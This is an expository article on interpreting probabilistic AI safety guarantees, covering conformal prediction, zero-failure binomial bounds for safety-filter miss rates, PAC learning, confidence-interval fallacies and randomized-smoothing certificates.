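# What the Probability in a Probabilistic AI Safety Guarantee Refers To

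## What a probabilistic safety guarantee is

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that an AI system, or a method applied to one, will behave in a specified way with at least a stated probability. Typical examples are "the set of labels contains the right one at least 90% of the time" and "with 95% confidence, the filter misses fewer than one harmful request in a thousand". The randomness can come from different sources, and readers can't interpret the number without knowing which source it refers to.

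A deterministic guarantee has the form "no input in this set causes a failure", and one counterexample refutes it. For an image classifier, the set is usually a small region around one picture, and the proof shows that every picture in the region gets the same label. Such proofs are hard for large networks. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes probabilistic methods as relaxing the worst-case requirement so that they can scale. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) compares the two kinds of guarantee using a safety margin, a number that is zero or more whenever the network's output is safe. The deterministic robustness level is the lowest margin over all outputs the network can produce from the permitted inputs, and finding it is generally an intractable optimization problem. The probabilistic level is the largest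 margin that the output meets or exceeds with a prescribed probability. A single very unlikely input can make the deterministic level negative without changing the probabilistic level.

### The certified event and the draw

A probabilistic guarantee needs a certified event and a draw, which a deterministic guarantee doesn't need. The certified event is the exact event that has the stated probability, such as "the set contains the true label". The draw is everything the guarantee treats as random. The guarantee treats everything else as fixed, even if it varies a good deal in practice.

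In some methods, the probability is over noise that the method itself adds. Randomized smoothing, which defends classifiers against tampered images, makes many copies of one picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The picture is fixed and only the noise is random. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) instead considers inputs that already consist of a known value plus a noise term, which is the only source of randomness. Engineers who add the noise themselves know its distribution, but a guarantee about noise already in the input depends on an assumed distribution, which anyone checking the guarantee also has to examine.

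The random draw can also be of data. Conformal prediction turns a model's raw scores into a set of plausible labels for each new input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains a version in which the user reserves some labelled images (500, say) that were not used to train the model and uses them to set a threshold. With n reserved images and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the set contains the true label with a probability between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n+1). For 500 images, the upper bound is 90.2%. This probability is an average over random draws of both the reserved images and the new image.

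When most people read a safety claim, they take its probability to be over randomly drawn deployment inputs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies filters in which a general-purpose language model follows a written instruction to answer "block" or "allow" to each request. The paper measures risk as the probability that the filter allows a request, given that the request is malicious and comes from the same distribution as the test data.

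Finally, a language model usually picks each next word or word-fragment at random from a distribution it computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's sampled answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. The paper distinguishes this from earlier work that sampled the prompts from datasets. Two models can have the same average failure rate across prompts but very different failure rates on individual prompts. For example, a model that always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand and a model that gives a harmful answer to every prompt once in a thousand tries both have an average failure rate of 0.1%.

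*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured this last kind of randomness by sending identical prompts to a model many times. One small open model failed on about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove random choice, and on about 7.6% at temperature 1. These averages don't distinguish prompts that always fail from prompts that fail occasionally. A comparison across four models gives better evidence of intermittent failure, because for each model, fewer prompts stayed free of failures under repeated sampling than under the usual three samples.

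In some guarantees, the probability comes from a mathematical model of the world, and the random draw is an event in that model, such as a part breaking. Many claims combine several draws.

### Independent and exchangeable draws

Two draws are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other. A series of draws is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if all the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. A series is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in any order. Every i.i.d. series is exchangeable, but picking requests at random from a finite log without putting any back produces an exchangeable series that is not independent, because a request already picked cannot come up again. A log read in date order is often not exchangeable, since users and their requests change over the year.

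Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, but the bound derived below requires independence, which testers have to arrange. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies whose inner workings are hidden, samples a new initial state and new disturbances for each test episode, so that a failure in one episode does not affect the next.

Prompts in a collection are often not independent. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) point out in the manuscript *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that shared authorship or a shared prompt lineage can invalidate the calculation. Suppose that 3,000 test requests are 300 templates with ten rewordings each, and that a filter stops or misses all ten versions together. The tester then has only 300 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is ten times weaker than with 3,000. Broadwater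 treats repeated answers from one model as independent, but calls this an approximation and warns that correlation would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

### The failure rate and the chance of being wrong about it

A claim based on test data contains two small numbers. The failure rate ε is the largest share of inputs on which the system is allowed to fail. The error probability δ is the chance of drawing a test sample that leads the tester to state a false limit on the failure rate. In "with 95% confidence, the filter misses at most 0.1% of harmful requests", ε is 0.1% and δ is 5%. The notation varies, which causes confusion. Papers on conformal prediction usually write α for ε, while papers on randomized smoothing usually write it for δ. Jawad and colleagues use α for the permitted miss rate, while Nazeri and colleagues use it for the chance that their interval is wrong.

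Better engineering lowers the system's failure rate, while more testing only lets the tester state a smaller ε or δ for the same system. It also matters which of the two probabilities is nested inside the other in the guarantee.

### The bound when nothing fails

The simplest way to get from test results to such a claim starts from a clean test. Let p be the filter's true miss rate, which nobody knows. The filter stops one randomly drawn harmful request with probability 1 − p, and it stops n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. Call u the rate at which a clean test has a probability of exactly δ:

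(1 − u)^n = δ, and therefore u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true rate were above u, a clean test would have had a probability below δ, so the tester reports u as an upper bound with confidence 1 − δ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect under study. The formula is a special case of the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, published in 1934.

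The general version allows for failures. For each possible count k, the bound u(k) is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. If the true rate is p, the bound is false only when the count is low enough that u(k) is below p. If m is the highest such count, then m or fewer failures have probability δ at a failure rate of u(m), and a lower probability at the higher rate p. So whatever the true rate is, the procedure produces a false bound in at most a fraction δ of tests.

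At 95% confidence, u ≈ 3/n when u is small, because ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996 and ln(1 − u) ≈ −u. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6.

| Independent trials, no failures | Upper bound at 95% | Rule of three | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.50% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.459% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.153% |
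| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 0.0153% |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than showing a much lower failure rate. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the upper bound on the failure rate by about half, and a tester can bring it back down with about 50% more trials. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

The formula can also be used to find how many trials a target rate requires. Mandap and colleagues calculate that showing a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Small tests support only weak claims. In a drug trial described by Carter and Woolson, none of seven patients loses hearing, which is enough to conclude at 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss is under 31%. They warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects.

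A few failures leave the bound usable but raise it quickly. At 90% confidence and 100 trials, it is 2.3% with no failures, 3.8% with one and 15% with ten, according to the table in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026).

Two procedural details change the result. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits δ between a lower and an upper limit, so the upper limit after a test with no misses is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n). For 3,000 trials at 95% confidence, that is 0.123%, against 0.0998% for the one-sided bound. The tester also has to fix n in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every miss will eventually get 3,000 trials in a row without one from almost any filter.

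### A filter that misses none of 3,000 requests

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 harmful requests independently from the harmful traffic that a filter will face, and the filter stops all of them. The upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. The developer can then claim, with 95% confidence over the draw of the test requests, that the filter misses at most 0.1% of harmful requests from the same source.

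The 95% refers to the selection of test requests. A different 3,000 might have included a miss, and if the developer could repeat the test many times, at most one test in twenty would produce a bound below the true rate. The true rate is fixed across these tests. The calculation does not give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that would require a judgement about which rates were plausible before the test.

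The 0.1% is a share of harmful requests only. A filter that blocks everything would pass this test, so Jawad and colleagues report both the miss rate and the share of harmless requests that get through. On one of their datasets, the classifier Prompt Guard missed 7% of attacks but let through only 14% of the harmless inputs.

The bound also assumes that the developer chose the filter before the test. If the developer tried twenty versions on the same 3,000 requests and kept one that missed none, each version had its own chance of missing none by luck. The standard correction, which Jawad and colleagues apply when they choose among twenty candidate instructions, divides δ by the number of candidates. This raises the filter's bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. Their own targets are far looser, with miss rates of at most 10%, 20% or 30% and δ at 10%. In every prompt-injection setting where they could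 certify an instruction, its miss rate on fresh test data stayed within the target.

The bound does not give the probability that the filter will miss a particular request. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, it either stops a given request every time or misses it every time, so the probability of a miss is 0 or 1, not 0.1%. Suppose one harmful request in 2,000 is in a language the filter cannot read, and the filter misses all of those and nothing else. Its miss rate is 0.05%, so the developer's claim is true even though every harmful request in that language gets through. A test of 3,000 harmful requests has about a 22% chance of including none in that language, in which case it would find no misses.

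Attackers widen the gap because they choose their requests and can try again. Jawad and colleagues let a simulated attacker send up to N versions of each attack and counted a success if any version got through. An instruction written by an ordinary prompt optimizer missed 37% of attacks on the plain test data and 80% by N = 40. An instruction they had certified at 10% missed at most 7% up to N = 100. They present this result as a diagnostic outside the guarantee, which covers single requests drawn at random.

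## Writing the claim out in full

Published safety claims are often as short as "95% safe". A reader can work out what such a claim promises by rewriting it with five blanks filled in: the certified event, the draw, what stays fixed, the order of "for every" and "with probability", and the number of uses. For the filter that stopped all 3,000 test requests, the answers are:

- The certified event is that the stated bound is true, meaning that the filter misses at most 0.1% of harmful requests.
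- The draw is the selection of the 3,000 test requests.
- The filter and the source of the harmful traffic stay fixed.
- "For every" comes before "with probability". For every true miss rate the filter might have, the test produces a false bound with a probability of at most 5%.
- The claim covers any number of later requests from the same source, but only as a rate. A filter that just meets the bound misses about 50 out of 50,000 harmful requests.

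The order of "for every" and "with probability 95%" changes what a guarantee claims. In a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, "for every ticket, with probability 95%, the ticket loses" is true, but "with probability 95%, every ticket loses" is false, because one ticket always wins. For the same reason, a developer who chooses among twenty versions of a filter has to divide δ by twenty, because all twenty bounds need to be true together.

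### Four forms of the claim

Most claims take one of four forms. In the formulas below, S is the data sample used to calibrate or train the system, X is an input drawn at random in deployment, x is one particular input, and Z is noise that the method adds. P_S means the probability over draws of S, and P_X and P_Z are defined the same way.

| Form | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input | for every x: P_Z[x is safe] ≥ 1 − δ | Whichever input one picks, the noise causes a failure with a probability of at most δ. |
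| All-inputs | P_S[every x is safe] ≥ 1 − δ | With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample produces a system that never fails. |
| Joint | P_{S,X}[X is safe] ≥ 1 − α | If someone draws a new sample and a new input together, the system fails on that input with a probability of at most α. |
| Two-level | P_S[ P_X[X is safe, given S] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ | With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample produces a system that is safe on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. |

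Randomized smoothing uses the per-input form, while the basic guarantee of conformal prediction is joint. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey the method's use in robots and other autonomous systems. They use the errors on K earlier cases to calculate an upper limit for the error on one new case, and their probability is over the draw of all K + 1 cases. They write δ for this single failure probability and call 1 − δ a confidence. A reader who knows δ from the two-level form could easily conclude that the limit holds for all new cases whenever calibration succeeds, which is a much stronger claim.

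*What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, a blog post by jjcherian, imagines a university admissions officer who wants a range for an applicant's final grade average. Conformal prediction can give her one, but its guaranteed probability is an average over both the earlier student records and the applicants. She probably wants a guarantee for the applicant in front of her, or for ranges based on the records she has, and conformal prediction's guarantee covers neither.

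The two-level form separates the records from the applicants. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) lists several names for it. Statisticians have studied such "tolerance regions" since the 1940s, and machine learning papers use the terms training-conditional validity or PAC coverage.

### The two-level form in PAC learning

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which Valiant asked when a machine can learn a yes-or-no rule from random examples for which the right answer is yes. In his definition, a learning algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, it produces a rule that never wrongly answers yes and wrongly answers no on at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases, weighted by how often they occur. The user can make h as large as necessary.

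The condition on false yeses takes the all-inputs form, and the condition on false noes takes the two-level form. Valiant ruled out false yeses only because the kinds of rule he studied made that possible, and he also described how to allow a small fraction of them. He used h for both the probability that learning succeeds and the fraction of errors, but remarked that separate parameters would be more precise.

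Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S different types. Someone draws marbles at random and wants to see enough types to account for all but 1% of the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws, where h is 100, give a probability above 99% of achieving this. For ten types, that comes to 2,921 draws. The 99% is the probability that the draws reveal enough types, and the 1% is the largest share of the marbles that may then belong to types not yet seen. No fixed number of draws could make it likely that every type has come up, because one type might account for only one marble in a billion.

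*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) restated Valiant's model with a separate ε and δ. The restated model requires the error rate to exceed ε with probability at most δ, for every distribution of inputs and every true rule in the class. In the paper's first example, a program learns what "medium build" means from the heights and weights of randomly chosen men. The true rule is a rectangle, from 150 to 185 pounds and from 5'4" to 6'0". The program returns the smallest rectangle that contains every sampled man labeled "medium build".

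This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the program makes mistakes only near the edges. To bound these mistakes, we can draw a strip along each of the four inner edges of the true rectangle, just wide enough that a random man falls into it with probability ε/4. If the sample includes a man in every strip, the total error is at most ε. A sample of m men misses a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, so it misses at least one of the four with probability at most 4(1 − ε/4)^m. That bound is below δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). With ε and δ both at 5%, 351 men are enough.

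The all-inputs form cannot be achieved here. If heights and weights vary continuously, the learned rectangle is practically certain to be slightly too small, so the probability of learning a rule with no errors is zero for any sample size. Errors are also more likely for some people than others. Most samples produce a rule that misclassifies a man of 150.1 pounds, but almost none produce a rule that misclassifies a man in the middle of the rectangle. The 5% error rate is an average over people of both kinds.

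### Twenty samples and twenty users

A small table lets us compare the forms exactly. Suppose the rows are 20 equally likely calibration samples and the columns are 20 equally likely inputs, each from a different user. Each of the 400 cells records whether a system calibrated on that row's sample is safe for that column's user. If 380 cells are safe, the joint figure is 95% wherever the 20 failures are.

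Three arrangements of the 20 failures give very different results for the other forms. The per-input line below treats the calibration sample, rather than added noise, as random.

| What to measure | One bad row | One bad column | One failure per row and column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: safe cells | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Per-input: safe samples for the worst-off user | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| All-inputs: samples that are safe for every user | 95% | 0% | 0% |
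| Two-level: samples that are safe for at least 95% of users | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With every threshold at 95%, the bad row satisfies all four forms. The bad column satisfies only the joint and two-level forms, and the scattered failures satisfy everything except the all-inputs form.

With one bad row, each user has a 95% chance of being safe before the developer draws the calibration sample. Afterwards, either all 20 users are safe or none of them is. With one bad column, 19 users are safe under every calibration and one user is always unsafe. Telling that user the system is "95% safe" is badly misleading, although the joint figure is correct. With scattered failures, every calibration leaves exactly one user unsafe, and each user was equally likely beforehand to be that one.

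The arrangement also matters when many people use the same calibrated system. Suppose 20 users, picked independently at random, each send it one request. The probability that no request fails is 95% with the bad row, but only 0.95^20, or about 36%, with the bad column or the scattered failures. The joint figure covers one use after one calibration and is the same in all three cases.

If ε and δ are both 5%, the two-level form doesn't distinguish the arrangements. If the developer instead requires a system that is safe for at least 99% of users, only the bad-row arrangement passes, because every sample in the other arrangements leaves one user in 20 unsafe.

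A joint guarantee of 95% doesn't imply a two-level guarantee with both numbers at 5%. If ten of the rows contain two failures each, 95% of the cells are still safe, but half of the samples produce a system that fails for 10% of users. A joint failure probability of α still implies that at most α/ε of the samples can have a failure rate of ε or more, since a larger share would by itself contribute more than α. For α = 5% and ε = 10%, the limit is 50%, which is the share in this example.

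In the other direction, Hulsman shows that a two-level guarantee implies a joint failure probability of at most ε + δ − εδ. With both at 5%, this is 9.75%. The table reaches this limit if one row has 20 failures and the other 19 rows have one each, for 39 failures in 400 cells. If a developer uses a calibration sample to set a filter's threshold, with a two-level guarantee of at most 0.1% misses at 95% confidence, the implied joint guarantee is only about 94.9%. This is because the two-level form doesn't limit failures after a misleading sample. The true joint figure may be much better, but showing that requires more information about the method.

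### What 1 − δ means after the draw

Before calibration, the developer could end up with any of the 20 rows. Calibration fixes one row, and the resulting system either meets the stated bound or does not, so 1 − δ, like the filter's 95%, describes the procedure.

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) discusses the same point for confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated from data to contain an unknown quantity. It distinguishes the random procedure from the fixed interval it has produced. The "fundamental confidence fallacy" is to assume that if a procedure is right 95% of the time, a particular interval it produced has a 95% probability of being right. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population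 studied, including experienced researchers. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory in the 1930s, considered whether the probability applies to a particular interval and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative". In his account, people who use the procedure decide to act as if each interval contained the unknown quantity, and rely on being wrong only at a known rate.

Morey and colleagues argue that treating the 95% as reasonable betting odds for the case at hand leads to contradictions, because the data can contain information that the procedure's overall success rate does not reflect. In their main example, rescuers are looking for the hatch of a sunken submersible. The hatch is exactly in the middle of the 10-metre vessel, which releases two bubbles from random points along its length. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the hatch lies between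 the bubbles half the time. The stretch between them is therefore a valid 50% confidence interval.

If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from opposite sides of the hatch, so the "50%" interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, the interval contains it only about 5% of the time. Both figures are correct long-run frequencies, but the rescuers would be foolish to use the 50% once they have seen the bubbles.

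The developer of the filter is in the same position if the 3,000 test requests turn out to be missing a language that appears in the real traffic. Such a sample gives less reassurance than most, but the 95% doesn't reflect that.

Bayesian statistics can give a probability for the case at hand. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates before the test, and updates it with the test results. If the prior treats all miss rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 3,000 requests without a miss give a 95.0% probability that the miss rate is below 0.1%. With this prior, the supposedly wrong reading of the confidence level, as the probability that the miss rate is below 0.1%, gives the right number.

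Stephens (2023) concludes from similar cases, in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, that when measurement error is normally distributed, the usual 95% interval has close to a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior is nearly flat around the measurement. The misreading therefore assumes a nearly flat prior, and it misleads only where that assumption is doubtful. Perezgonzalez (2017), commenting on Morey and colleagues, likewise suggests that the distinction may make no practical difference when both sides assume uninformative priors.

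For a safety filter, the assumption can matter a lot. Suppose that out of 10,000 comparable filters, 9,500 miss 0.15% of harmful requests and 500 miss 0.05%. In a test of 3,000 harmful requests, each of the worse filters has a 1.1% chance of missing nothing, and each of the better ones has a 22% chance. About 105 of the worse filters and 112 of the better ones will therefore miss nothing. The developer of each claims a miss rate of at most 0.1%, and nearly half of these claims are false. The 95% confidence level is still correct because it applies to all 10,000 tests, and only about 1% of all the bounds are false. The filters that miss something receive higher bounds, which are true.

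The flat prior gives a different answer because it puts most of its weight on miss rates such as 20% or 50%, which a clean test rules out much more easily than a rate of 0.15%. Anyone who wants a probability for this particular filter has to decide which prior is closer to the truth, and 3,000 clean results aren't enough to decide that.

Morey and colleagues accept this drawback and want researchers to report the prior with the result. In safety work the drawback can be serious. The confidence bound holds whatever the true miss rate is, but the Bayesian probability depends on a prior that an outside reviewer may dispute, and a developer who wants to launch has a reason to choose a favourable one. The two approaches also have different aims. Of the intervals proposed in the submersible example, only the Bayesian one has a 50% probability of containing the hatch once the bubbles are visible,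 but by Neyman's standards it is worse than some of the others because it includes wrong locations more often.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, try to avoid choosing a prior. They object that conformal guarantees average over many data sets nobody has observed, and they derive a bound for the observed data that is meant to hold under the worst possible prior. Their method takes the n observed losses, adds one with the highest possible value, and gives the n + 1 losses random weights that sum to one. The weighted total is a pessimistic estimate of the system's average loss. After a clean test, every observed loss is 0 and the added one is 1, so the total equals the weight on the added loss. It exceeds a value b with probability (1 − b)^n. Setting this to 5% gives b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the ordinary confidence bound.

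But this can't be a valid probability for every prior on the miss rate. Someone who was certain before the test that the filter misses 0.15% of requests is still certain after a clean test, and so assigns zero probability to a rate below 0.1%. Snell and Griffiths avoid this problem by making an assumption about where the observed losses rank within the full distribution of losses. Before the test, the distribution of these ranks doesn't depend on the system. They use the same distribution after the test, whereas a full Bayesian analysis would update it using the prior and the results.

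## Randomized smoothing and probability over added noise

Randomized smoothing, whose guarantee takes the per-input form, defends image classifiers against attackers, who can often change the label with an alteration too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every sufficiently small alteration, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

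In randomized smoothing, a theorem bounds how far a picture can be altered without changing the answer, given how often the classifier gives each answer on noisy copies of the picture. Nobody can calculate those frequencies exactly for a large network, so they are estimated by sampling. Only the sampling has a probability of error, which the user can choose.

### The smoothed classifier

The method starts with an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. A picture x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The noise Z adds an independent random amount to every number, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

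g(x) = the label c with the highest P_Z[f(x + Z) = c].

The label g(x) is fixed even though its definition involves noise, because it depends on the probabilities over all possible noise, not on any particular sample. Similarly, a country's average height is a fixed number even if nobody has measured everyone.

Let p be the probability of the most likely label. If p is above one half, g gives that label to every picture whose distance from x is less than

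R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is about 1.16.

This simplified version of the theorem assumes that a single rival label gets all the remaining votes. The full version uses an upper limit q on the probability of any other label, and its radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If the top label gets 40% of the votes and no other gets more than 10%, the simplified version certifies nothing, while the full version gives a radius of about 0.51σ.

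The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. According to Cohen and colleagues, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it much farther, a distance of about 194. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small malicious one.

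The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, which can have any design and size and can itself be random. If the software clips noisy pixel values back into the permitted range, the theorem still applies, because the clipping can count as the first step of f. The choice of f does affect the size of the radius. An ordinary classifier was not trained on pictures this noisy and may label them badly, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy pictures.

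### Why the radius covers every perturbation

Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies of x as "cat", and an attacker changes x by a perturbation v of length r. The noisy copies of the new picture form the same bell-shaped cloud, but centred on x + v. The proof must show that f still labels more than half of this new cloud as "cat". It does this by finding the worst possible f, which labels a share p of the old cloud as "cat" but as little as possible of the new one.

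For normal distributions with the same σ, the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old cloud's rises steadily in the direction of v and is constant at right angles to v. The worst f assigns the label "cat" where this ratio is lowest, which is everywhere on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. Any other f with the same p assigns "cat" to points beyond the boundary in place of some on the near side. The ratio is higher beyond the boundary, so the share of "cat" in the new cloud goes up. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two hypotheses apart.

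Only the position of the boundary remains to be found. Along the direction of v, the old cloud is a one-dimensional normal distribution, so a boundary with a share p on its near side lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The centre of the new cloud is closer to it by r. The share of the new cloud on the near side is therefore

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. This share is above one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

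With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 90.8% of the votes, and one of length 1.0 leaves it with at least 62.8%. At length 1.16, the worst case is a tie. The calculation does not depend on the direction of v, so the result holds for every perturbation of a given length, including any that an attacker might find.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius anyone can certify without knowing more about f. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed answer changes. The actual classifier may be much more robust than this worst case. In their one-dimensional example, f gives one label inside a short interval and another everywhere outside it. If the interval is short enough, g gives the outside label at every point, so no perturbation can change its answer. But at the centre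 of the interval, the outside label may win only 54% of the votes, and the theorem then certifies a radius of just 0.1σ.

### Estimating the votes

The procedure that issues certificates, CERTIFY, first labels a small number of noisy copies (100 in most of the experiments) and takes the most common label as its estimate of g(x). It then labels a fresh set of usually 100,000 copies and counts the votes for that label. The two sets have to be separate for the same reason that a developer has to choose a filter before testing it. From the count, CERTIFY calculates a lower bound on p with the exact binomial method. The calculated bound is above the true p with probability at most δ, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the label and the radius that the theorem gives for this bound. Otherwise it abstains.

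In the table below, all the bounds use 100,000 noisy copies and δ = 0.001.

| Votes for the label | Lower bound on p | Radius as a multiple of σ | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 98.9% | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 99,900 | 99.87% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81 | 1.91 |

The last row gives the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. Even if f gives every possible picture the same label, so that the true radius is infinite, 100,000 unanimous votes only support a lower bound of δ^(1/n) on that label's probability, which is the same bound as for a test without failures. The radius grows very slowly with more samples. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million.

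Written out in full, the guarantee is:

for every x: P_Z[CERTIFY abstains, or g gives the returned label at every distance below R] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here Z stands for all the noise that CERTIFY draws. "For every x" comes before the probability, so the guarantee holds for unusual or maliciously chosen pictures as well as typical ones. "At every distance below R" comes inside the probability, so if the noise sample is not misleading, the certificate is true for all those perturbations at once. An attacker who reads the certificate and then searches for an exception will not find one. Such a search could succeed under a weaker guarantee that the certificate fails with probability at most 0.1% for each perturbation separately.

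The error probability δ is correct only if the calculation accounts for every bound it uses. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, examine the full version of the theorem, which needs an upper bound on the rival labels as well as a lower bound on the top one. They found errors in how some earlier methods divided δ among these bounds and give a counterexample to simply halving it. With 1,000 labels, we don't know before sampling which will come first or second, so a valid calculation covers all 1,000 bounds and divides δ by 1,000. Delattre and colleagues use a first sample to sort the labels into a few groups, then estimate the groups' probabilities from a fresh sample, so they only have to divide δ by the number of groups.

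### Errors across many certificates

The 0.1% applies to one run of CERTIFY on one picture. Cohen and colleagues ran it on all 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. At δ = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. If every run had exactly a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that all 10,000 certificates were true would be about one in 22,000.

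The true number of errors is probably much lower than 10. A lower bound slightly above the true p produces a radius slightly larger than the theorem allows, but the network may still be robust at that distance. The guarantee doesn't establish this, however. Claiming that every certificate in the set is true requires a smaller δ for each one. With δ = 10⁻⁷, the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 is at most 0.1%, whether or not the errors are independent.

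This stricter claim reduces the certified radius only slightly. The ceiling for unanimous votes falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and the radius for 99,000 votes at σ = 0.5 falls from about 1.15 to 1.13. A developer who publishes many certificates therefore has little reason to leave δ at 0.001. In the paper's experiments, certified accuracy (the share of pictures that get both the right label and a certificate of at least a given radius) was likewise not very sensitive to δ.

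The correction is also small for a claim about the share of pictures. Cohen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true certified accuracy that allows for false certificates. On 500 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, CERTIFY gave 49% the right label and a radius of at least 0.5. By this bound, the true share for those 500 pictures is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence over the noise.

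That 48% describes the 500 pictures tested. A claim about ImageNet as a whole has a second source of uncertainty, the choice of pictures. If the 500 were a random selection, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points either way, far more than the uncertainty from the noise. Testing more noisy copies of the same pictures would not narrow this margin, no matter how many were added.

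As with the twenty versions of a filter, keeping the best of several results raises the limit on the probability of error. The limit rises to 2% if a developer publishes the largest radius from twenty runs on one picture. If the developer tries several noise levels, the certificates also apply to different classifiers, because each σ defines its own g.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies for each prediction. The prediction was correct for 69% of pictures. For another 30%, it matched g's label, but that label was wrong. CERTIFY can give a wrong label a large radius because it doesn't use the correct one. Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified pictures, so measuring it requires a labelled test set. In deployment, nobody can tell from the certificate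 whether the label is right.

Many pictures get no certificate, or one with only a small radius. The 2019 ImageNet results show how the tradeoff between accuracy and radius changes with the noise level. Each entry from the third column on is the percentage of pictures classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| Noise σ | Right label | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Ceiling on the radius |
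|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

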